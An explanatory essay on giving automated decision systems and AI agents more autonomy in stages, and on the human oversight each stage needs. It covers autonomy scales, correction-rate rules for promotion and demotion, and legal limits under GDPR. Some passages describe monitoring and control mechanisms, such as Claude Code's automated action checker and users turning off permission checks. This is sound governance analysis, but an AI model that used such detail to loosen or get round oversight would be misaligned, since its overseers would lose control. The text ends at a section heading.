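# Raising the autonomy of automated decision systems in stages, and the human oversight this requires

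## What it means to give an automated system more autonomy

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, decisions about people, money, access or other systems. Banks use such systems to stop suspicious payments, online platforms use them to remove posts, and welfare agencies use them to check claims. Organisations often introduce a system in stages, so that it first advises staff, then acts once a member of staff agrees, and eventually acts alone. Each stage raises the system's autonomy, meaning how much it may do before a human must act. Whoever deploys the system sets its autonomy and can lower it again.

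Such a system usually consists of components, each with its own task, such as detecting fraud or gathering account data. According to InfoQ (2025), the British online bank Monzo separates the service that computes facts about a transaction (recent payment patterns, account history, earlier signs of fraud) from its controls, the rules that run on those facts. For each transaction, the software works out which controls apply and then loads the facts they need. This separation makes it easier for engineers to test a new rule on past payments and simulate its effects before applying it to live ones. Monzo has reason to introduce new rules fast, since fraudsters adapt quickly. UK Finance, the industry's trade body, put fraud losses in the UK at £1.17 billion for 2024.

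A system can be more capable than any of its components. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a data-repair system at ExxonMobil in which one component receives a request and routes it to sub-agents that find gaps in drilling-sensor data, read job logs and run repairs. They rate each sub-agent one level lower in capability than the whole system, because only the whole system turns "find and fix data gaps" into a plan and carries it out. An organisation that assessed only the individual components would therefore underestimate the system's capability.

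### One payment at five settings

Suppose a bank runs a payment system of this kind, and a customer sends £2,400 to an account she has never paid before. The fraud detector gives the payment a high risk score.

In shadow mode, the most cautious setting, the system only records whether it would have held a payment, and the bank compares this with what its analysts did. At the next setting, the system advises an analyst by showing her a score and the reasons for it, and she places a hold herself if she finds them convincing. Under prior approval ("human in the loop"), the system prepares the hold, which takes effect only if the analyst agrees. Under supervision ("human on the loop"), the system holds the payment at once, while an analyst watches the queue and can release it. At the last setting, the system holds or releases payments with nobody watching, and an auditor reviews a sample of the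 cases a month later.

The detector may produce the same scores and make mistakes at the same rate at every level of autonomy, but the level determines what happens when the analyst is unavailable. Under prior approval, a payment is held only if she approves the hold, so a case she misses may let a fraud through. Under supervision, the hold stands unless she reverses it, so a case she misses may leave an honest customer's payment stuck. A later audit can't prevent either error. The auditor can get the customer's money back and have the rule changed, but this helps future customers more than the one already affected.

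Commercial products often mix these arrangements. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 AI agents, programs that plan a task and act on it with software tools. Three command-line agents asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands. Four browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as logins and payments. Five products offered a "watch mode" for critical actions. Two of the five browser agents did not let the user intervene once a task had started, and for four of the 30 products the researchers found no documented way to stop the agent. They worked from public documents and correspondence with developers, so some of those four may have an undocumented way to stop the agent.

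Someone also has to decide which cases reach the analyst. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, distinguish checkpoints, where the system pauses at a fixed step whatever it has produced, from escalation, where the system itself stops and requests human input. A bank that sends every transfer above £10,000 to an analyst has a checkpoint. If the detector passes on only the cases in which its confidence is low, the bank relies on escalation. Escalation saves analysts a great deal of time, but how well it works depends on whether the detector's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. Analysts won't see the errors it makes with high confidence.

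### The parts of a decision

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a decision, such as the payment decision, into four parts: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An organisation can automate each part to a different degree. The paper offers its model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far.

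The bank could fully automate the gathering of information, since no analyst can read through an account's history in the moment before a payment leaves. It could also automate the scoring, leave the choice to the analyst, and have the software place the hold as soon as she clicks. The bank could then truthfully report that a human makes every decision to hold a payment. Yet she would base her decisions on facts the software had selected and a score it had computed, and she would never see the payments it had scored as harmless. Parasuraman and colleagues observe that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Here it would turn an investigator into a checker of the software's conclusions, which creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

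### Two scales of autonomy

Numbering degrees of automation goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their scale has ten levels, from level 1, where the human does everything, to level 10, where the computer does everything and ignores the human. The sharpest change is between level 5, where the computer acts if the human approves, and level 6, where it acts unless the human vetoes within a set time.

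Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, start from the person instead. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user, and they name five levels after the role that remains for the user. Their illustration is an imaginary agent with a fixed model, fixed tools and one request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Only the user's role varies:

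- An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for a summary or a piece of code.
- A collaborator shares out the plan with the agent, works alongside it and can take over any of its tasks.
- A consultant comments, pauses the agent and asks for changes, but the agent leads, and there may be no way to take control from it.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a signature for a consequential action.
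- An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Applied to the bank, the two scales match only roughly.

| What the payment system does | Level in Sheridan and Verplank | Nearest role in Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Offers options or a single suggestion | 2–4 | Operator |
| Proposes a hold and waits for agreement | 5 | Operator if every hold waits, approver if only serious ones do |
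| Places the hold unless the analyst objects in time | 6 | No close match |
| Places the hold, then informs the analyst | 7 | Observer, if she can only watch |
| Informs her only on request, or only when its own rules call for it | 8–9 | Observer |

The table omits collaborator and consultant because they describe two parties sharing a long piece of work, whereas the ten levels describe a single decision. The approval row can describe an agent with very little autonomy or a great deal. An agent at the lowest of the five levels waits for its user's approval before every action it proposes, while an agent at the second highest waits only before consequential ones.

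The same level number can also mean different things in different frameworks. In the scheme that Zheng and colleagues use, A3 means that a person supervises, and that each action needs approval unless someone can reverse it or limit the damage. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), A3 means that the system carries out consequential actions on its own within set bounds. The roles are more widely used than any one numbering. For example, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, adopts them. But definitions of the roles also vary. Safin and Balta let the observer intervene, which makes the top level a form of supervision, while the observer in the original framework can only shut the agent down.

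The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to such ladders altogether. In a 2020 paper on the STS Roundtable site, he argues that a one-dimensional scale can represent only situations in which more automation means less human control, and that it implies full automation is the goal. He quotes Sheridan's own remark that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected". The payment system supports the first objection, because an analyst whose software gathers the account history for her has more automation and, if anything, more control over the case. The second objection applies less to Feng and colleagues, who state that more autonomy does not simply mean a better agent.

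### Why capability does not settle the matter

Some researchers argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a highly capable agent consult its user before each step, or let a less capable one run unattended on a simple, well-defined job.

Zheng and colleagues, most of whom work at ExxonMobil's technology company, apply the same idea with one five-level scale for what a system can do and another for what it may do. They judge their data-repair system capable of open-ended work on its own, but the company has a person monitor it and approve its consequential actions because a bad repair can corrupt data that other systems depend on. The company can move this system between advice and supervised action without reassessing its abilities. A second system answers engineers' questions about oil and gas wells. It could carry out tasks under supervision,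 but the company allows it only to advise, because nobody can check its answers against an independent record or undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. Both accounts come from insiders and give no figures on outcomes, so they suggest that a large firm can manage capability and permission separately but don't show how much harm this prevents.

Autonomy is harder to separate from capability than it sounds. Zheng and colleagues treat capability as a ceiling on autonomy, and their table gives the simplest tools only the lowest level. This fits older automation badly, because a rule that blocks every payment to a blacklisted account needs neither intelligence nor anyone's approval. Feng and colleagues propose to measure an agent's autonomy by running it alone on a set of tasks, then adding help from a user until it passes a chosen threshold. The amount of help it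 needs determines its autonomy level. This procedure responds to the criticism, repeated by Lassiter and Bent (2026) in *Defining AI Agents*, that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks alone. But the minimum help an agent needs is itself close to a measure of capability. Testing an agent in isolation can't show what level of autonomy a deployer has actually chosen, because that depends on settings and staffing.

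Those settings can differ within one system. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building an AI model with the help of AI, puts experimentation and deployment at level 4 of 5 and the design of the model's architecture at level 2. Staufer and colleagues found a similar spread in products for sale. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, requires approval of actions by default, but an agent that starts automatically when data changes can run in the background without approval. In such cases, the customer sets the agent's autonomy by filling in a template.

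A system's autonomy is separate from what it can affect. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unattended has, in the terms of Feng and colleagues, high autonomy and low agency. Safin and Balta add that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action and its practical consequences, regardless of who approved it. The bank can lift a hold in minutes, but it may never recover money that has reached a thief. They conclude that a system with more autonomy should be able to affect less, because fewer people are ready to correct it.

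### Detecting a breach and choosing the response

The scales do little to distinguish finding that someone has probably broken a rule from deciding what to do about it, a distinction that matters a great deal to the customer. In the four-part model, detection is part of analysis and the response is part of choice. For the £2,400 payment, the detector only produces a risk score. The bank may then warn the customer, delay the payment, block it, restrict her account, suspend it or refer the case to a person. The harm from a mistaken score depends heavily on which of these enforcement methods the bank uses, since a needless warning takes a few seconds of her time while a needless suspension may leave her unable to pay the rent.

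A bank can give software freedom over one task but not the other. It might let the detector flag payments without human review, but have every flag trigger the same four-hour delay. Or it might let a component choose among all six responses, but require an analyst to approve each choice. The delay-only system acts with far more autonomy, but it cannot choose what happens to the customer.

Anyone who deploys such a system must therefore decide how its autonomy should rise and who chooses the enforcement method. They can raise autonomy through stage gates, which are stated conditions the system must meet before each increase, raise it by some other route, or never let it go beyond the point where a human agrees to each decision. People can fix the enforcement method in advance for each kind of breach or let a component pick from a limited menu.

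## The case for raising autonomy in stages

Supporters of raising autonomy in stages argue that an organisation should give a system little freedom at first, record how well it performs, and remove human checks only once the record is good enough. Nobody can fully test a system before it handles real cases, they argue, so its first real cases should be ones where a mistake does little harm. They also point out that people can't check every decision by hand once there are many thousands, so the organisation needs a principled way to choose which checks to drop.

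The idea of raising autonomy in stages is older than today's AI agents. IBM feared that large computer installations were becoming too complex for people to run. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003) proposed systems that would configure, repair and protect themselves in line with goals set by an administrator. They expected automated functions to begin by collecting information for administrators, then to suggest actions, and later to make and carry out lower-level decisions. People would make fewer decisions, mostly about larger matters.

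Kephart and Chess thought it virtually impossible to build a test system as large and complex as a real one, so they suggested running a new component alongside an established one that did similar work. They were vaguer about when to move to the next stage, which they expected to happen as the technology improved and people's "faith" in it grew. Faith is a poor criterion because it can grow without the system improving. Later proposals are mostly attempts to base the decision on evidence instead.

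By 2026 raising autonomy in stages had wide support. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading AI companies and government safety institutes, produced a consensus report after a meeting in Singapore that May. They recommend relaxing approval requirements once performance data show that an agent is reliable, rather than having developers fix its level of autonomy in advance. They drew heavily on companies' own documents and call their findings on agents exploratory, so the report is good evidence that experts favour staging but weak evidence that it prevents harm.

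In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), IMDA, Singapore's government body for media and information technology, advises organisations to limit their exposure at first. They can start with trained or experienced users, a short list of secure tools, or lower-risk internal systems. An organisation can therefore introduce an agent in stages without changing how often a human has to approve its actions.

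### From reports to full action

In the usual sequence, a system at first only reports, then previews its actions, practises them where they can do no damage, acts within limits, and finally acts freely. *Safe Rollout*, a guide from the code-hosting service GitHub for teams that automate work on their software projects, covers every stage except acting within limits.

Suppose a team wants software to find duplicate bug reports and close them. In report-only mode, the software posts a list of likely duplicates, and a bad list wastes a few minutes of the team's time. In the preview, which GitHub calls "staged" mode, the software prepares each change exactly as it would make it, including the comment it would post, and a team member can inspect the change before anything happens. In a shadow evaluation, the software closes reports in a separate test project. This can expose faults that a preview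 can't, such as two runs closing the same report at once or the software lacking a permission it needs. After that, the software may act on the live project.

GitHub recommends the shadow evaluation only when making the change could itself go wrong. If the main risk is poor judgement, a preview is usually enough.

GitHub's shadow evaluation differs from the bank's shadow mode, in which nothing takes effect anywhere. The bank would probably want both. It can use shadow mode to check whether the fraud detector would have held the right payments, but it needs a test version of its payment system to check whether an instruction to hold a payment stops that payment.

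These comparisons depend on accurate records. GitHub advises teams to save each prediction when the software makes it rather than reconstruct it from logs later. It also warns against treating every later edit as a correction. If a clean-up script reopens 300 bug reports overnight, that method would count 300 mistakes by the software. GitHub therefore wants teams to record whether a person or a program made each change, and whether they trust that source.

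Limited action is the first step that affects real people or systems. IMDA describes how GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, handled it. In October 2025 GovTech gave two AI coding assistants to its own developers only. It kept the assistants away from critical infrastructure and blocked them from using MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. During this phase, GovTech set up central logging and ran attacks on its own safeguards. The second phase was beginning when IMDA published its account in May 2026. It extends the assistants to developers in other agencies, then to outside vendors and contractors, and adds approved outside tools a few at a time.

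GovTech learned from the first phase, for example, that requests for approval were tiring its developers, so it let them run some commands without approval inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the assistant can affect. The published account shows that a large agency can introduce agents in stages and use the time to build controls. But it contains no error rates and no pass mark, so readers can't tell what result in the first phase would have stopped the second.

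### A rule for promotion

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages of autonomy, from agents that only recommend to agents that act freely within set policies. It argues that progress through the stages should depend on demonstrated reliability rather than assumed readiness. Applying this principle requires a numerical threshold for reliability.

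In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026), who work at the company Pheo, propose a rule with numerical values to be filled in. They designed it for agents that learn to work like a particular professional. Each task has four tiers of autonomy. In the first, the agent only observes. In the second, it writes drafts in isolation, and a human reviews every one. In the third, its outputs can take effect, but only after a human approves them. In the fourth, the agent acts by itself under continuous monitoring, and a human steps in when something unusual happens.

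Moving from observation to isolated drafts needs only a human's authorisation after a period of observation. Every later promotion depends on the correction rate, the share of outputs that a human had to correct. Weber and Taneja divide the outputs for a task into consecutive windows of equal size that don't overlap. If N is the number of outputs in a window, the correction rate in window t is

ρ(t) = corrected outputs in window t ÷ N

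The agent moves up a tier only if all of these conditions hold:

- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier: ρ(t) < ρ(t − 3).
- The correction rate is no higher than a fixed ceiling: ρ(t) ≤ c.
- If the organisation has a validated way to score quality automatically, at least a share p of the outputs in the window reach an acceptable score.
- A human has explicitly authorised the promotion, and the system has recorded this.

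Weber and Taneja chose a gap of three windows so that the rule would tolerate normal variation but still detect real improvement. They leave the window size, the ceiling and the quality thresholds to whoever applies the rule.

Suppose the bank's system drafts replies to customers who ask why their payment is on hold, and the bank uses windows of 50 replies and a ceiling of 5%.

| Window | Replies corrected, of 50 | Correction rate | Rate three windows earlier | Meets both correction conditions? |
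|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 18% | None | No |
| 2 | 6 | 12% | None | No |
| 3 | 4 | 8% | None | No |
| 4 | 2 | 4% | 18% | Yes |

Promotion first becomes possible in the fourth window, the earliest with another window three places before it. By then the system has written 200 replies, and its rate has fallen from 18% to 4%, which is under the ceiling. If the bank also scores quality and requires 90% of replies to reach an acceptable score, at least 45 of the last 50 must do so. A manager must still authorise the promotion, and she can refuse it however good the figures are.

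The outcome depends on very few replies. Five per cent of 50 is 2.5, so the bank can accept two corrections but not three. One more corrected reply in the last window would have raised the rate to 6% and blocked the promotion.

The improvement condition can also block systems that are good from the start. If staff correct one reply in every window, the rate stays at 2%, well below the ceiling, but the system never qualifies because the rate never falls. A system with no corrections in the first window could not be promoted in the fourth, since no rate can be lower than zero. Yet a system with five corrections in the first window, one in each of the next two and two in the fourth would qualify, although its rate had just risen. An organisation could avoid blocking good systems by waiving the improvement condition for any task that stays well under the ceiling for several windows.

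Weber and Taneja don't specify whether the count starts again after a promotion. If it doesn't, the fifth window in the example would be compared with the second, and two corrections would be enough for a further promotion, to acting alone, after only 50 replies at the new tier. The bank would do better to start a new count, because the earlier windows came from a stage when replies could not reach a customer.

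Under the rule, few corrections count as a sign of competence, but they may also mean that reviewers have stopped checking carefully. Weber and Taneja therefore recommend planting occasional test errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

### Why each task has its own record

A system's record on one task is poor evidence about another, and an average across tasks can hide a high error rate on one of them. Suppose a system handles 900 password resets, of which staff correct 1%, and 100 changes to staff permissions, of which they correct 20%. Its overall correction rate is 2.9%. If the ceiling were 5% across all tasks, the system would pass and be allowed to change permissions without review.

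Tasks also differ in how much harm a mistake does. IMDA describes the case of Dayos, a Singapore automation company that replaced its system for internal IT requests with an AI agent. Before launch, the company scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, with no engineer involved. The employee who made the request confirms the result, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

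Dayos based these levels on a risk assessment, not on a record of good performance, so its agent did not earn its autonomy over password resets in the sense that Weber and Taneja intend. This seems reasonable where mistakes do little harm and staff can undo them. But Dayos also counts access requests among its fully reversible tasks. An engineer can withdraw access granted by mistake, but that doesn't undo the disclosure if someone has already read a confidential file. Anyone who lets a task skip the early stages because it is reversible should check what harm a mistake could do before it is reversed.

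Separate records would also keep rare tasks under human approval for a long time. A task that comes up ten times a month would take 20 months to fill four windows of 50. That delay is fine for security changes but wasteful for minor ones. The organisation could use smaller windows, but then each correction would count for more.

The boundaries between tasks are also hard to draw. IMDA warns that several agents working together can behave in ways nobody could predict by testing each one alone, and that small changes to one part of a complex system can have larger effects elsewhere. A bank's fraud detector and the component that writes to its customers may each have an excellent record, but together they may send honest customers notices that their accounts are under investigation. The bank therefore needs a record of how the two perform together before it gives them more autonomy.

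### Why demotion is faster than promotion

In Weber and Taneja's scheme, the system returns a task to a lower tier, without needing human authorisation, when the correction rate exceeds a demotion threshold or when a measure of the agent's uncertainty indicates that the inputs have become too unfamiliar. To regain the higher tier, the agent must meet all the promotion conditions again, including new authorisation from a human.

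The reason is that leaving a failing system in charge does more harm than keeping a good one under approval for too long. An unnecessary month of approvals means the bank pays its analysts for some work it didn't need. If a failing system stays in charge for a month, customers suffer from every error, and the system may make thousands of decisions before a committee meets.

Suppose the bank sets a demotion threshold of 10%. After the promotion, staff correct two replies in each of the fifth, sixth and seventh windows, then six in the eighth. The correction rate rises to 12%, and the system immediately loses its new tier. Even if engineers fix the fault at once and the rate returns to 4%, the ninth and tenth windows fail the improvement condition, because the rates three windows earlier were also 4%. The eleventh passes because its rate is lower than the 12% in the eighth. The system loses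 its tier after one bad window but needs three more windows, or 150 replies, to become eligible again.

A system with three or four corrections in a window falls between the 5% ceiling for promotion and the 10% threshold for demotion, so it stays at its current level. If the bank used one figure for both, the system might move up and down from week to week by chance.

A threshold based on the rate of corrections is badly suited to rare, serious errors, because a reply that reveals another customer's account details counts the same as one with a clumsy sentence. An organisation can add triggers that respond to particular events. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one in Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. In auto mode, an automated check reviews the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. After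 three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve its actions.

Demotion also depends on somebody noticing errors. At the top tier in Weber and Taneja's scheme, a human intervenes only in exceptional cases, so staff will record fewer corrections even if the quality of the work hasn't changed. A bank that relied on those corrections alone could see its correction rate fall while the system got worse, so it would need to keep reviewing a random sample of replies after the promotion.

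The right response to a demotion depends on its cause. Weber and Taneja distinguish three cases: the agent has got worse, the professional has changed her methods, or the standard of judgement has moved. Only the first calls for undoing recent changes to the agent. In the second, the agent needs new examples to learn from, and in the third, the organisation has to revise its scoring and recalculate the old results. But the diagnosis can wait until the system is safe. Kephart and Chess imagined an accounting system that installs five new modules and finds faulty output from three of them. It first goes back to the old version, then works out which of the three is to blame and sends the details to a developer.

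That order works easily for software with an old version to return to. When the fallback is a person, that person has to be available and still know how to do the job. IMDA warns that staff can lose basic skills as agents take over their work, and may then be unable to carry out critical processes by hand when an agent fails. If the bank has moved its analysts to other jobs, a demotion will stop the wrong decisions but leave a long queue of cases undecided. A credible plan for demotion therefore includes paying for staff capacity the bank hopes not to use, which reduces the savings from automation.

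### How far the pilot supports the rule

Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot of the software behind their scheme, using an openly available collection of material on a professional's methods and 40 to 60 prompts in each arm of the experiment. One AI model wrote the answers, and another scored them from 0 to 1 on six qualities, including whether an answer was well grounded, offered a realistic next step and stayed within safe limits.

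The first arm tested preparation. When the model could only look up passages in the material, its answers averaged 0.717. Generating several answers and choosing the best raised the average to 0.780, and combining answers with different strengths raised it to 0.803. After Weber and Taneja turned the material into structured guidance on the professional's methods and style, the average reached 0.957.

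In the second arm, they moved the requests to a new topic. The average fell only slightly, to 0.930, but the score for offering a realistic next step was just 0.770. Switching to the method of combining answers raised that score to 0.905 and brought the average back to 0.957. The average alone would not have shown the larger fall in that one quality, which supports their decision to track the six qualities separately.

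None of this tests the promotion rule, because no task moved up or down a tier and Weber and Taneja report no correction rates from human reviewers. An AI model produced the scores before any human check, and the paper has no confidence intervals or significance tests. Weber and Taneja say that the pilot illustrates the mechanism and does not establish a general result. The pilot suggests that software can detect a decline and respond to it while running. It is still unknown whether agents promoted under the rule make fewer harmful errors than agents promoted by a manager's judgement.

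### How autonomy rises without a plan

Supporters of stage gates also argue that people give systems more autonomy even without gates, but do so with no record and no agreed standard. This argument does not depend on any particular rule.

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, repeated requests led people to stop paying close attention to what they approved. Some people used a setting that turns off all the requests, even though its name contains the word "dangerously".

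Experienced users of Claude Code give it more autonomy than new users do, according to usage figures that Anthropic published in February 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with roughly 750 sessions behind them. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's interpretation is that people stop approving each step and instead supervise the agent, intervening when something goes wrong.

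The longest uninterrupted stretches of work also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of work step length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose steadily rather than jumping when Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that greater capability was not the only cause.

These figures don't prove that experience made anyone more trusting. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's own study, cautions that some users may have been adjusting the default to suit preferences they already had. People who complete 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten. And nearly half of the agent activity on Anthropic's public interface for developers is software engineering, where people can often undo a mistake, so welfare officers or bank analysts might behave differently.

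According to Anthropic's data, by June 2026 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer, without asking. About 5% allowed every such command. Another 43% allowed a general-purpose programming tool such as Python. These users may believe they have approved one tool, but they have in effect approved almost everything, since a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. The share of users with such permission rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

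Outside these rules, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Anthropic published these numbers to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that the requests worked badly. Still, the numbers are hard to dismiss because they count what users did.

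A user who clicks "don't ask again" gives the system more autonomy. She decides in a second, perhaps in the middle of other work, based on the command in front of her, and sets no standard for taking the permission back. In the bank example, a similar step took 200 reviewed replies and a manager's authorisation, and the system would have lost its new tier automatically if the quality of its work had declined.

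The data don't show that these users were wrong. In February, Anthropic thought people were giving its models less freedom than the models could handle, and many of the informal promotions may have been sensible. But nobody can tell which ones were, because nobody recorded beforehand how well the agent had done on each kind of task.

The same figures are also a warning that people will look for a way round a stage gate if it is slow or asks too much of them. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because requests for approval were tiring its engineers and pushing them towards switching off the checks entirely. To keep people from bypassing its gates, a company has to stop individual users from changing the settings, and it has to review requests for promotion to the next stage quickly enough that people are willing to wait.

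## The case for decisions that always keep a human

Some people who accept stage gates for most tasks argue that certain decisions should never pass the last gate, however good the system's record. On this view, a bank could let software answer customers or briefly delay a payment, but a member of staff would have to agree before the software closed anyone's account. Supporters give several reasons for this. Some justify requiring a person to approve each decision beforehand, while others justify only giving someone the power to correct it afterwards.

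### A hearing before someone who can change the outcome

Someone who stands to lose a great deal should be able to explain her side to a person who can change the outcome. The customer sending £2,400 in the earlier example may be paying the undertaker who is arranging her mother's funeral, and the fraud detector has no field for that information. The bank can learn from the detector's track record how often it is right about customers in general, but she wants an answer about her own case.

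The idea that some decisions should always involve a human is decades old. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), a French law of 1978 barred courts from relying solely on automated processing when a ruling involved an assessment of someone's behaviour. An EU directive extended the principle to other kinds of decision in 1995.

The difficult question is when the hearing should happen. A bank could let the software act and hear the customer on appeal. That seems fair enough if the appeal is quick and she loses little in the meantime, but much less fair if she misses a rent payment while she waits. She also has to know that there is a decision to appeal. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, points out in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that people may not realise an automated system has made a decision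 about them. The right to be heard therefore supports prior approval mainly where serious harm would occur before an appeal could be decided.

### Who answers for a mistake

Nobody can sue, dismiss or shame software, so supporters of a permanent human role conclude that a person should take responsibility for any decision that seriously harms someone and be able to explain why it was right.

An organisation remains legally responsible for a decision even if no member of staff looked at the case. Richard Nevinson of the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said in October 2026 that the autonomy of AI agents is "not an excuse for poor compliance" (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). The argument for keeping a human therefore has to be that corporate responsibility isn't enough, because a company can pay a fine without anyone in it having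 thought about the customer.

But adding a person can put the blame in the wrong place. The EDPS uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. An analyst who has a minute per case and no access to the underlying data would be in that position. If the bank can't give her real control, responsibility would more fairly fall on the manager who set the system's level of autonomy.

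### Harm that nobody can undo

Raising autonomy in stages relies on early mistakes doing little enough harm that people can learn from them. That reasoning fails when a single mistake does permanent harm. Suppose a welfare agency's system wrongly stops one benefit in every 10,000 it reviews. Over a million reviews, 100 people lose money they were owed. The agency might reasonably accept that rate if it repays them within days. But if some of them have already lost their homes, repayment doesn't restore what they had, however low the error rate is.

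Caseworkers also make mistakes that can't be reversed. If they wrongly stopped five benefits in every 10,000, replacing the system with caseworkers would harm 500 people instead of 100. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to add a human check to an accurate system rather than return to unaided human judgement. The case for this check also depends on the reviewer noticing at least some of the system's errors without introducing too many of her own, which needs to be tested in experiments.

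### The argument against fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) base their case on risk rather than rights. The four researchers, from the AI company Hugging Face, sort agents into five levels by how much the AI model controls what a program does. At the first level, the model does not affect what the program does next. At the second, it chooses between paths a developer has written. At the third, it chooses how to use the program's tools. At the fourth, it also decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

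The last step matters most for security. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might create a breach they did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that actions that look safe individually can combine in harmful ways, and a track record of single actions may not reveal this.

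They compared benefits and risks for 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and efficiency. They found that more autonomy can make an agent more helpful and efficient, but also raises the risks to safety, privacy and security. They saw no clear benefit in full autonomy. As a historical example, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by checking one warning system against another.

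They also consider the opposing arguments that full autonomy would help researchers understand human intelligence and that a fully autonomous general AI could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. They reply that people should keep some control over such an AI too. This reply mostly restates their position, because they don't show that the benefits would remain if people kept that control.

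Their comparison rests on published research and product marketing, not on measured rates of harm. They also argue against a narrower class of systems than the title suggests. They define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", so a coding agent confined to a sandbox would not qualify. They ask for reliable overrides and firm limits, which is much less than requiring a human to approve every action.

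Mitchell and colleagues' scale also doesn't measure how a decision affects the person it is about. Software that only chooses between "hold" and "release" ranks near the bottom, yet it can leave a customer unable to pay her rent. They make a reasonable case for permanent limits on powerful agents but offer little help in choosing which decisions about people need a human, and legislators have had to make that choice themselves.

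### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. As Rijo explains, it allows them only when the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. European regulators read the article as a ban that applies even if no one complains. They also hold that a decision still falls under the ban if a human gives it only a token review.

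On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice largely stopped companies from exploiting the word "solely" by having one company calculate a score and another make the formal decision. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the lender decided. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have to.

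The judgment matters for any bank that buys its fraud scores from a supplier. If the bank's analysts hold nearly every payment with a high score, the supplier's score may fall under Article 22 even though an analyst confirms each hold.

A temporary measure can also fall under the article. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud and deactivated others, some permanently, for low customer ratings. The drivers could not earn money through the app while blocked. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator that received the original complaint, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's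 *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has appealed. In a Reuters story carried by Euronext, the company said fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations.

Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed rewriting it in a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the member states' first compromise draft appeared to drop the change, according to the digital rights group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 and must next negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing article applies until those talks produce a new law.

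### Britain's looser rule

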